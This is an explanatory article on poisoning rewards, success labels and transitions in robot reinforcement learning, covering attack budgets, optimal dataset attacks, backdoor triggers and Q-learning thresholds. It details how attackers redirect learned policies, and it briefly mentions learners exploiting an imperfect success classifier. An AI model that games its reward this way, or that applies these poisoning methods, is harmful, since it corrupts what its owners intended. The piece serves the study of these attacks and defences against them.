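# Poisoned rewards and success labels in robot reinforcement learning

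## How a robot learns from rewards and where they can be altered

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use it to teach robots to grasp, sort and assemble objects, because it is usually easier to recognise a job well done than to write down every movement it requires. The reward is then the main, and sometimes the only, evidence of what the robot's owners want. Someone who can alter the reward or the results of the robot's actions during training can change what the robot learns. Security researchers call such interference poisoning. It was used against other software before robots. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology,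 trace the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms.

### A robot that puts cups on a shelf

Suppose a robot arm has to put cups on a shelf. At each moment, the state includes the positions of the arm's joints and the cup. The robot chooses an action, such as moving the gripper slightly or letting go. The world then passes to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the robot receives a reward. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a learning task. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Cameras show only part of the state, since one cup may hide another, so *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a partially observable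 version of the model.

The robot tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards over an attempt. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total discounted future reward the robot can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. A robot with correct Q-values would only need to pick the action with the highest Q-value.

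It has to learn them, however. Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, keeps a table of Q-values and corrects one entry after every step. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard form of the correction:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next state, and α the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The robot also explores by picking a random action with a small probability ε, so that it doesn't settle too early on mediocre behavior.

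A small example shows how a false reward affects this rule. Suppose the gripper holds a cup over the front edge of the shelf. If it lets go, the cup falls and the attempt ends with reward 0. If it moves inward for one step and then lets go, the cup stands and the reward is 1. With γ = 0.9, letting go at the edge is worth 0 and moving inward is worth 0.9, so the robot moves inward. If someone labels every dropped cup a success, the Q-value of letting go at the edge climbs towards 1. This is more than the 0.9 for moving inward because the reward comes one step sooner, so the robot learns to drop cups.

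Fewer false labels might achieve nothing. If only a share p of the drops is falsely labeled a success, letting go earns an average reward of p, and the policy changes only once p exceeds 0.9. An attacker who also marks a share q of the genuine placements as failures lowers the average reward for placing the object to 0.9 × (1 − q). Mislabeling half of the drops and half of the genuine placements is then enough, since 0.5 is more than 0.45. The numbers are artificial, but real attacks also face a threshold that depends on the gap in reward between good and bad actions.

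A physical robot encounters too many states to list their Q-values in a table. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate Q-values from camera images and joint readings, and a second, the policy, to choose actions that the critic rates highly. The critic's training target is still the reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, so an altered reward enters at the same place as it does with a table.

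Luo's robots learn online. They attempt the task, their networks are updated, and they try again with the new policy. Other robots learn from a stored dataset. In *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026), a policy first learns to imitate human demonstrations and then attempts the task autonomously. The researchers sort these attempts into successes and failures and improve the policy using only that fixed dataset. Zhang and colleagues consider stored data easier to attack because the attacker has access to all of it at once, whereas an online attacker has to decide whether and how to alter each reward as it arrives.

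### One attempt, from camera to changed policy

*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop for a group of robots whose tasks include restocking grocery shelves. In each attempt, a robot receives a written instruction and images from three cameras. Its policy produces a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the cameras take new images. This repeats until the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. The reward is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 everywhere else. Software splits the attempt into records, each holding a state, the movements, the reward and the state that followed, and puts them in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. A central computer draws records from the buffer, mixes them with older data, updates the critic and then the policy, and periodically sends the new policy back to the robots.

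Only the last record of a successful attempt carries a reward. The next-state term in the critic's target passes credit back to earlier movements, so the final movements gain value first, then the ones that led to them, and so on back to the start. A false success (a failed attempt labelled a success) spreads back the same way and raises the estimated value of much of what came before the failure.

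The method in *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) has a similar dependence but uses a different calculation. Its robots, which fold laundry and make espresso, receive −1 for every step, 0 at a successful end and a large penalty, −C_fail, at a failed one. A value network learns to predict the total reward from each moment to the end of the attempt. With k steps to go, that total is −k if the attempt succeeded and −k − C_fail if it failed. Changing one success label therefore shifts the training target at every step of the attempt by C_fail. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns images and an instruction into movements. It trains on all the actions, each tagged as better or worse than a threshold according to the value network's estimates.

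Amin and colleagues retrain in rounds. Each round starts from the original pretrained networks, not the previous round's, and uses all the data collected for the task so far. A false label would therefore affect every retraining while it stayed in the dataset. Deleting it would end its direct effect at the next retraining, but attempts collected by the misled policy would remain.

These loops depend on a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded, and often a person makes it. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), operators give yes-or-no labels for as many as 96 robots that share one policy, and in the usual set-up described in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), a person presses a key. In other systems, a classifier detects success from the camera image. The classifier in *PAKT* (2026), a system for assembly tasks such as inserting memory modules, outputs a score between 0 and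 1, and the reward is 1 whenever the score exceeds 0.85. Luo and colleagues typically train their classifier on about 200 positive and 1,000 negative examples, which take about five minutes to gather.

An attacker could interfere at several points along this path:

- **The judgement or the reward.** The attacker might be the person who labels, might fool or replace the classifier, or might edit the stored value afterwards. Where the learner receives only a yes or a no, the attacker can do no more than flip it. A numerical reward allows small shifts as well.
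- **The transitions.** Suppose an accomplice slides each cup inward just after the robot lets go at the edge. Every success label is then true, and the robot still learns to let go at the edge.
- **The observations.** The attacker changes what the sensors report, so that the learner attaches correct rewards to the wrong states.

Altered transitions and altered observations can overlap. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) treats both as ways to teach a learner false dynamics. An attacker can change the settings of the simulator in which the learner trains, or consistently swap the states that the learner sees. Wu and colleagues also list the robot's actions and the policy network as targets. They found that most published attacks disturb the state, and relatively few target rewards or actions.

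### What the attacker wants and knows

An attacker's least specific aim is to make the robot perform worse, without requiring it to fail in any particular way. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the attacker's success as making the best policy found in training perform as badly as possible.

A more demanding attacker wants the learner to adopt a particular behaviour, called the target policy. Zhang and colleagues allow this policy to be partial, so the attacker specifies a set of acceptable actions for each state and includes every action in states that don't matter to the attack. Our saboteur, for example, might care only about what the gripper does at the shelf's edge. An attacker might instead want a trojaned policy, which behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears.

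These aims correspond loosely to what Vassilev and colleagues call availability, targeted and backdoor poisoning. The targeted category fits poorly because it covers attacks that corrupt a model's outputs on a few chosen inputs, while a target policy may prescribe behaviour across the whole task, including how the robot gets from one state to the next.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the task model and the learner. In Zhang and colleagues' version, this includes the current table of Q-values but not the outcome of future random choices. White-box settings assume the attacker knows a lot, which Vassilev and colleagues defend as a test against the worst case. A black-box attacker has to work from observation, but authors disagree about how much that allows. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the black-box attacker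 first estimates a model of the task and then uses it to plan the attack. Xu and colleagues' attacker sees each state, action and reward as it occurs but lacks the memory or computing power to learn from the history. Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box, and might know the network's design but not its parameters.

### Measuring how much the attacker changes

An attacker with unlimited control over the rewards could substitute another task, so researchers impose an attack budget, though they do not agree on the unit for measuring it.

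Zhang and colleagues let the attacker shift the reward by up to Δ at every step. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measure the budget as the sum of the absolute changes over all of training. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the budget includes a poisoning rate, the share of time steps with a corrupted reward. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) allows at most K flipped labels. These labels record which of two responses a person preferred, not whether a robot succeeded, but flipped success labels can be counted the same way. The paper also distinguishes flipping from injection, in which the attacker enlarges the dataset with invented examples.

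Several papers combine limits on the attack, and their notation is easy to confuse because C has different meanings. Xu and colleagues write C for the number of altered steps and B for the largest change at any step. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), B again limits the change at each step, but C is the total amount of change allowed, and the attack must stop once it reaches that total. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives separate bounds for the number of manipulations and the amount of contamination.

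Suppose the cup robot makes 1,000 attempts of 200 steps each. The table shows three invented attacks in the different units. The first and third attacks flip the same 20 labels. In the first, a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. In the third, the reward follows Amin and colleagues' rule with a failure penalty of 500.

| Alteration | Labels flipped | Largest change at one step | Total change | Share of steps | Share of attempts |
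|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 failures marked as successes, reward 1 or 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.01% | 2% |
| Every reward shifted by 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 failures marked as successes, penalty 500 | 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 2% |

The first two attacks have the same total, but their largest changes differ by a factor of 10,000. The totals of the first and third differ by a factor of 500 because of a choice the robot's designer made, even though the act is the same. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the best policy, but it would make an equivalent attack look ten times as large. The percentages also mislead, because the same 20 labels make up 0.01% of steps but 2% of attempts, and if only 100 attempts failed, the attacker has relabelled a fifth of the failures.

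Converting an attack budget from one unit to another requires the scale of the rewards, the length of an attempt and the number of attempts. Sometimes even these are not enough. For example, a cap of Δ per step gives only the maximum total change (Δ times the number of steps), because an attacker may leave most steps alone. A result that a "small" budget is enough means little without its unit, and two such results in different units do not show which learner is weaker.

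### Errors and attacks that are not poisoning

Success labels are often wrong even when nobody has poisoned them. Luo and colleagues' classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on evaluation data, but they can still produce false positives and false negatives, and the team collects extra examples when it finds these errors. In the robot experiments of *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, a competing reward model did not reliably distinguish near-successes from successes. The success rate failed to improve reliably, and people had to keep intervening. The learning rule treats accidental and planted false successes the same way. Their patterns differ, though, because an attacker can choose which attempts to mislabel and can change that choice once somebody starts checking.

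A badly designed reward is a different kind of fault. If the classifier responds to a cup-shaped patch near the shelf, the robot may discover that holding the cup in front of the camera earns as much reward as putting it down. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) warns that learners quickly exploit any imperfection in a learned success classifier, and proposes that the robot keep asking a person whether particular outcomes count as success. This exploitation also makes a classifier's accuracy figure less reliable, because training steers the policy toward images that the classifier mistakes for success. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues excludes flaws that arise without an adversary.

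Attacks on a policy that has finished training are a separate category, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that adds small disturbances to a trained policy's state readings to lower its total reward. (The paper uses "target policy" for the victim's own policy, not for a behaviour the attacker wants.) The disturbances do not change the policy itself, so its behaviour should recover when they stop, whereas a poisoned policy keeps its fault. If a robot continues to learn while it works, however, an evasion attack can also poison it, because the misleading readings may enter the buffer it learns from.

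## The cheapest change to a stored dataset

Because stored records stay fixed until training starts, an attacker can calculate in advance the smallest alteration that produces a chosen behaviour. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) worked out this calculation for two kinds of learner in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*. Both learners first use the records to estimate how the task works, then plan as if the estimates were true.

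### Making the target policy the best one

The dataset holds T records, one for each step. The simpler learner keeps a table of estimates for each state and action. It estimates the chance of reaching a given next state as the share of matching records in which that happened, and the reward as the average of the recorded rewards. The white-box attacker sees every record and knows how the learner forms its estimates. Ma and colleagues let this attacker change any reward by any amount, but not the states or actions.

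Call the original rewards r⁰, the altered ones r and the target policy π†. The attacker looks for the r that minimises

‖r − r⁰‖_α

while meeting three conditions for every state s and action a:

- R̂(s, a) = the average altered reward recorded for a in s
- Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π†(s′))
- Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε, unless a is itself the target action

Here α sets how the size of the change is measured, and is not a learning rate: α = 1 adds up the absolute changes, α = 2 takes the square root of the summed squares, and α = ∞ uses only the largest absolute change. The margin ε is included because without it the target action could lead by any amount above zero, and there might be no smallest change to find.

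The attacker's search contains the learner's planning, which takes a maximum over actions. The third condition already forces the target action to be the best one, so Ma and colleagues replace the maximum, which makes the problem look hard, with that action's Q-value. The transition estimates P̂ do not depend on the rewards, so they act as constants and all the conditions are linear. Because the objective is also convex, standard software finds the true minimum.

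A solution also exists for every target policy. If each target action has a Q-value of ε and every other action has a Q-value of 0, the second condition gives a reward of (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for the rest, which the attacker can enter directly. When the rewards are success labels that the attacker can only flip, a solution is no longer guaranteed and the problem is no longer convex.

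Ma and colleagues also bound the cost in advance. Let Δ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action's original Q-value falls short of leading its best rival by ε, and let n_min be the number of records for the rarest state-action pair. Then

½(1 − γ) · Δ · n_min^(1/α) ≤ lowest cost ≤ ½(1 + γ) · Δ · T^(1/α)

With γ = 0.9 the two ends lie at least 19-fold apart, so this is a rough guide.

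Ma and colleagues' smallest experiment has two states and four records. Staying in either state earns 1, moving to the other earns 0, and the attacker wants the learner always to move. With ε = 1 and α = 2, the best attack swaps the rewards, an alteration of size 2; the bounds allow anything from 0.1 to 3.8. They then applied reward shaping to the same records, a legitimate technique that alters rewards to speed up learning while keeping the best policy the same. Shaping changed the rewards to 0 for staying and −1 for moving. Each reward again changed by 1, so the size was again 2, but the learner still stayed where it was, which shows that the size of an alteration is a poor guide to its effect.

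In a grid world, the learner loses 1 for entering a white cell and 10 for entering a grey one, and earns 2 at the goal. The attacker wants it to take a short cut through the grey cells. With α = 2, the attack altered rewards along both routes, and the total change measured 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards. With α = 1, it altered only one reward, adding 3.27 for "going up" at the goal, where the learner can repeat that action forever. The extra reward from arriving early then makes up for two penalties of 10. An inspector who checked only the rewards along the short cut would find nothing wrong. In a second grid, with a near goal and a more valuable distant one, the attack sent the learner to the distant goal by altering 12 of 124 rewards.

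The other victim is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller from engineering. It assumes that the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and that the loss (the reward with its sign reversed) is a quadratic function of both. The best policy is then a linear rule, a = Ks + k, and the attacker can only induce rules that are optimal for some quadratic loss. The exact attack problem is hard to solve because the learner's fitting step constrains the loss to be well-behaved. Ma and colleagues moved those constraints into the attacker's problem, which makes it stricter but convex. Their solution may therefore change the dataset more than necessary.

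The attack was tested on a simulated vehicle whose state is its position and velocity. The learner had 400 records of random driving and, on clean data, learned to steer to the point (0, 0). The attacker wanted it to stop near (0, 1). On the poisoned data, it learned exactly the target policy, which differed from the clean one almost entirely in the offset k, with little change to the matrix K. With α = 1, the attack altered 10 of the 400 rewards by a total of 5.44, or 0.26% of the sum of the rewards' absolute values. Such small changes may have been enough partly because the learner fits a single quadratic formula to all 400 rewards, so a few well-placed changes alter the formula everywhere, whereas in a table each altered reward changes only one average.

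### Changing where actions lead

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, let the attacker alter either the rewards or the transitions. Their learner maximises its average reward per step over an endless run, which suits cyclic jobs, and they assume that every policy keeps returning to every state. The attacker succeeds if the target policy's average reward exceeds every other policy's by at least ε. With 100 states and two actions in each, there are 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 other policies, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the target only has to beat, by this margin, the 100 policies that differ from it in a single state.

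For the neighbour that takes action a in state s, they define

χ(s, a) = (neighbour's average reward − target policy's average reward + ε) ÷ (share of time the neighbour spends in s)

and set it to 0 if the result is negative. Lowering the reward of every non-target action by its χ always works. The cheapest reward attack therefore costs at most ‖χ‖_p, where p plays the part of Ma and colleagues' α. It costs at least half of the largest χ multiplied by an overlap coefficient, the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. If two actions lead with certainty to different states, they have no overlap. The lower bound is then zero, so for a task with predictable transitions it rules nothing out.

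Transition attacks are harder to compute, because changing the transitions also changes how often each policy visits each state. They are impossible when all the rewards in a task differ by less than ε, because no change to the transitions can then make one policy outperform another by ε. This happens, for example, when every attempt gets a reward of 0.

Rakhsha and colleagues give a condition under which a transition attack does succeed. Their construction picks the state with the lowest value under the target policy and redirects non-target actions towards it. For this to work, the bad state must be bad enough. Let β be the target action's advantage in immediate reward, plus the amount by which its expected next state is better than the worst state, minus a small allowance because the attacker may not erase any transition completely. The condition is

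β(s, a) ≥ ε · (1 + D)

for each action that the attacker has to suppress, where D is the longest expected travel time between two states under the target policy. The share of an action's transitions that the attacker then redirects is at most

Λ(s, a) = (χ₀ + ε · (1 + D)) ÷ (χ₀ + β)

where χ₀ is χ with ε set to 0. The total cost is at most 2‖Λ‖_p, the 2 arising because probability taken from one state and given to another counts twice. There is a lower bound as well, but it shrinks with the fraction of each original transition that the attacker must preserve, which Rakhsha and colleagues set at 0.0001 in their simulations.

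Those simulations use a chain of four states in which the attacker wants the learner to always move right. Reward attacks were feasible at every margin up to 1, but transition attacks only up to 0.85. The general transition attack took 3.3 seconds to compute, and the reward attack took 0.01 seconds. With 100 states, the transition attack took 157 seconds and the reward attack took under one second.

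In the online version, the attacker draws each reward and next state from the poisoned task while the learner is training. Rakhsha and colleagues assume a learner whose regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such a learner departs from the target policy in an ever smaller share of steps. The total change the attacker makes may still keep growing, because an attack that alters the rewards of target actions must do so every time the learner takes them. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore alter only the other actions. The average change per step then falls towards zero for any learning algorithm that meets this assumption. (For Q-learning, there are sharper results on how large each change must be.) On a stored dataset, leaving target actions alone can require much more change in total, so the attack that changes the least is different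 for a dataset and a live learner.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version, cover discounted rewards and let the attacker change rewards and transitions together. Each kind of change has a price, C_r for rewards and C_p for transitions. Rerouting an action from a good state to the worst one is better value than rewriting its reward when

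γ · C_r · (value of the good state − value of the worst state) > 2 · C_p

If both changes take equal effort and γ = 0.9, the two values must differ by more than about 2.2 for rerouting to be the better choice. Where a success earns 1 and everything else 0, values never differ by more than 1, so by this rule an attacker should alter labels. Where failure carries a penalty in the hundreds, as it may in Amin and colleagues' scheme, rerouting achieves more for the same effort. The effort assigned to each change is a modelling choice, and nudging a real cup may be far harder than editing a file.

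All of these attackers know the task in advance. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker that knows neither the task nor the learning algorithm. The attacker faces many learners that train one after another on the same task. It gives the first few a reward of 0 or 1, chosen by coin toss. No action is then better than another, so a learner that is good at finding small differences has to keep trying all of them while the attacker records the true rewards and transitions. Once its estimates of these are precise enough, the attacker lowers the rewards of non-target actions for every later learner, by enough to work even in the worst task consistent with the data. The average attack cost per step approaches zero as the learners become more numerous and train for longer, much as it does for an attacker who knows everything.

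This theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states in which every policy visits every state. Under the attack, the first learners would also learn nothing useful, and their owners would see that.

### Flipping success labels

An invented example shows how the number of records matters when the rewards are success labels. Suppose a robot's log contains ten trials of grip A, nine of them successful, and ten trials of grip B, six of them successful. With ten trials per grip, each flipped label changes one grip's success rate by ten percentage points. Three flips produce a tie, and four, or 20% of the labels, put B ahead. The attacker can do this by marking B's failures as successes, A's successes as failures, or some of each.

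Now suppose that the log holds 1,000 trials of A, 900 of them successful, and the same ten of B. Flipping B's four failures changes 0.4% of the labels and raises B's success rate to 100%, above A's 90%. Lowering A's rate below B's instead would take 301 flips. Raising B's rate above A's by flipping B's labels takes more than n × (p_A − p_B) flips, where n is the number of trials of B and p_A and p_B are the two original success rates, regardless of how many trials of A there are.

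An attacker can therefore promote rarely tried actions with small changes to the dataset. Ma and colleagues' lower bound reflects this because it depends on the rarest state-action pair. Rakhsha and colleagues' measure of the size of an offline attack does not, because it counts a change to a table entry once, however many records lie behind that entry.

However, a learner that simply compares averages is easy to fool. A more careful one subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each average, and this allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) use error margins of this kind for their attacker's own estimates. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the allowance at 95% confidence is about √(1.5/n), or 0.39 for ten trials and 0.04 for 1,000. After the four flips, B scores 0.61 and A scores 0.86, so the learner stays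 with A. Since B has no failures left to flip, the attacker would also have to mark 249 of A's successes as failures to make the learner switch, for a total of 253 flips, or 25% of the labels.

This caution helps only when one grip has far more trials than the other. With ten trials of each grip, both get the same allowance and four flips still suffice. In an intermediate case, where B has 80 trials, 48 of them successful, flipping all 32 failures lifts it just past A and changes 3% of the labels. An attacker who can add records could also succeed by making the original four flips and adding 68 invented successes for B. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts additions, deletions and alterations as poisoning, both for single records and for whole attempts.

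### Deep learners trained on fixed data

Learners with neural networks take a related precaution by staying close to behaviour that the dataset covers well. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that such a learner finds nearly the best policy among the well-covered ones. Promoting a grip with ten trials would probably achieve little against it. The attacker needs a bad policy that the data cover well and must alter the rewards until that policy appears better than every good one.

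In the policy contrast attack, the attacker has the full dataset but does not know which algorithm the learner will use, and wants only to make the learned policy perform badly. The attacker first trains a policy on the same data with the sign of every reward reversed, which yields roughly the worst policy the data support. The attacker also trains a set of good policies, five in the experiments. If a recorded action is close to what the bad policy would do, the attacker raises its reward, with larger increases for closer matches. If an action is close to a good policy's choice but not to the bad policy's, the attacker replaces its reward with a low value.

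Xu and colleagues limit both the change to each record and the total change. Each limit is the change needed to flip the signs of a randomly chosen 30% of the rewards. Flipping a reward's sign changes it by twice its size, so the limit on the total is about 60% of the summed size of all the rewards. The attack on Ma and colleagues' vehicle needed a change of 0.26%, but the learner was much simpler and the attacker knew it completely.

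The tests use simulated walking and running robots. "Medium" data come from one mediocre policy, "medium-replay" data from that policy's replay buffer, and "medium-expert" data from a mediocre policy and an expert one. TD3-BC, IQL and CQL are widely used offline learning algorithms. The attacker always trained with a different algorithm from the victim's. For comparison, Xu and colleagues adapted two attacks that Xu, Zeng and Singh had designed for online learners, which promote or penalise the actions of a randomly chosen policy. Higher scores mean better performance.

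| Data and learner | No attack | Random 30% reversed | Policy contrast | Random policy promoted | Random policy penalised | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 | 81.3 | 13.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 | 97.4 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 1.1 |
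| Walker2D medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 | 37.5 | −0.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 | 19.2 | 0.7 |

The policy contrast attack lowered the summed score by 32%, compared with 15% for random reversals. It was the most dependable attack tested, doing the most damage in four of the six cases, but a cruder attack did more in the other two, and far more on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data. Xu and colleagues note that designers of corruption-resistant offline learners had tested them only against random attacks, and such tests may make a defence look stronger than it is.

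In the Walker2D medium row, the learner kept 83% of its score even with every reward reversed, because data from a single mediocre policy contain few examples of much worse behaviour. Replay data contain a wider range of behaviour, and learners trained on them lost nearly all of their score under full reversal. This is a concern for anyone who trains robots on their own past attempts, since those logs include many failures.

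Xu and colleagues also ran four algorithms on one poisoned dataset. The attack harmed all four, though AWAC held up best. Halving the permitted change per record, with the total unchanged, made the attack slightly more effective. The main practical obstacle is that the attacker needs the whole dataset.

Later attacks try to do more damage with the same amount of tampering. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier attacks for applying a rigid limit to every record, and instead concentrates the changes on records with large temporal-difference errors, where the critic's estimate is furthest from its training target. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) targets the dataset's coverage, which cautious learners depend on. *CS-GBA* (2026) plants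 a hidden trigger and limits the attacker to 5% of the data. The attacker gives the altered records a high reward, such as the 75th percentile, so the false values need not stand out as extreme.

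## How large a reward change must be to redirect Q-learning

Zhang and colleagues worked out how large each reward change must be for an attack to succeed against a learner that is still training, rather than one with a stored dataset. They found one size below which the learner is safe and a larger one above which the attacker can always win. Their theorems do not settle the wide range in between.

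### What the attacker sees and changes

The attack targets tabular Q-learning. When the learner takes action a in state s, the environment returns a next state s′ and a reward r. The attacker adds δ to the reward before it reaches the learner, which then makes its usual update with r + δ in place of r.

Each reward change δ must lie between −Δ and +Δ, but the attacker can alter any number of steps, with no limit on the total change. This white-box attacker knows the task and sees the learner's current Q-table at every step.

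Zhang and colleagues score an attack by counting the steps at which the learner's Q-table conflicts with the target policy in at least one state the attacker cares about. An attack is feasible if the expected count stays finite over an endless run. The target actions then eventually have the highest Q-values permanently, although the learner still makes random exploratory moves.

Capping each change models an attacker who can slightly alter every reward, for example by biasing a sensor. *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) instead studies an attacker who can alter only a small fraction of the rewards, but by any amount. It proves that ordinary Q-learning can then end up with arbitrarily large errors. The average reward shifts by the fraction altered times the size of the change, so if the size is unlimited, altering even a small fraction can shift the average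 by any amount.

### Why the learned values stay near the true ones

The central theorem is that, after enough training, every entry in the table lies within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true Q-value, whatever the attacker does. The proof compares the victim with two hypothetical learners that start from the victim's table and go through the same states and actions. One receives every true reward plus Δ, and the other every true reward minus Δ.

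All three tables start equal. Suppose that at some later step no entry in the victim's table exceeds the matching entry of the "plus" learner. The next correction combines the old entry, the reward and the best next-state value, with the same weights in both tables. All three values are at least as large for the "plus" learner, so its new entry is too. The ordering therefore holds at every step, and the same argument shows that no entry in the victim's table falls below the matching entry of the "minus" learner.

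Neither imaginary learner faces an attacker who changes tactics. Each one just learns a task with slightly different rewards, so the standard convergence result for Q-learning applies to it. Adding Δ to every reward raises every Q-value by

Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − γ)

and subtracting Δ lowers it by the same amount. The victim's table ends up between the two. With γ = 0.9, a change of 0.01 per step can move a Q-value by at most 0.1.

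The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, and the learner must keep trying every action in every state. Its learning rates must also shrink, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already found the factor 1/(1 − γ) for a weaker attacker, who makes the same change whenever the same state and action recur. Under this attack, the learner faces a single false task and converges to its solution. The argument with two imaginary learners also covers an attacker who reacts to the learner and may keep the Q-table from ever converging.

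### The three thresholds

Q* denotes the true Q-values. The shortfall in a state is the highest Q* of any action minus the highest Q* of any target action.

- Δ1 = ½(1 − γ) × the smallest gap, over all states, between the best action and the runner-up
- Δ2 = ½(1 − γ) × the largest shortfall
- Δ3 = ½(1 + γ) × the largest shortfall

If Δ is below Δ1, the learner eventually reaches the correct policy and keeps it. The attacker can raise one action's Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ) and lower another's by the same amount, and the two changes together are smaller than the gap between the actions, so their order stays the same. If Δ is below Δ2, the attacker eventually fails to enforce the target policy, because from some step on the learner always ranks a different action first in at least one state. This guarantee is weaker, since the learner may not settle on the correct policy either.

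If Δ is above Δ3, an attack exists that works. Zhang and colleagues build it backwards from the Q-table they want the learner to end up with. In the states that matter, they raise each target action's Q* by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower every other action's by the same amount. They then calculate the rewards that would make this table correct:

R′(s, a) = Q′(s, a) − γ · (expected best Q′ in the next state)

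The first term changes by at most Δ/(1 + γ) and the second by at most γΔ/(1 + γ), so no reward changes by more than Δ. The target actions lead by at least 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ), which is positive when Δ exceeds Δ3.

Since Δ2 and Δ3 depend on the same shortfall, their ratio is always (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 19 for γ = 0.9 and 199 for γ = 0.99. The robots of Wang and colleagues use a discount of 0.9999 per movement and choose 30 movements at a time, so the discount per decision is about 0.997 and the ratio is about 670. The theorems therefore leave a wider range of attacks undecided in long tasks, where the discount has to be close to 1.

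### One state and two actions

Suppose a machine has one state and two actions, which earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, and γ = 0.9. Always taking the better action is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking the worse action once and the better one afterwards is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.6. The gap is 0.4, so Δ1 and Δ2 are both 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, and Δ3 is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

The attacker's simplest option is to always lower the better reward by Δ and raise the worse one by the same amount. According to Huang and Zhu, such a fixed attack works if and only if, under the false rewards, departing from the target policy for a single step is always worse than following it. With one state, this means 0.6 + Δ must exceed 1 − Δ, so Δ must be above 0.2.

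An attacker who adapts the reward changes to the learner's behavior still needs a Δ of at least 0.2. Suppose the learner ranks the worse action first from some step onward. The reward for that action is never more than 0.6 + Δ, so its Q-value ends up no higher than 10 × (0.6 + Δ). The reward for the better action is never less than 1 − Δ, and each update moves that action's Q-value toward its reward plus 0.9 times the worse action's Q-value. The worse action therefore stays first only if its Q-value is at least 10 × (1 − Δ). Both conditions can hold only if Δ is at least 0.2.

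In this example, then, the smallest reward change that gives lasting control is ten times Δ2 and slightly more than half of Δ3. Δ3 is critical only for the attack that Zhang and colleagues constructed, although Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call it the critical threshold and recover the margin 2(Δ − Δ3)/(1 + γ) as a special case of their own test.

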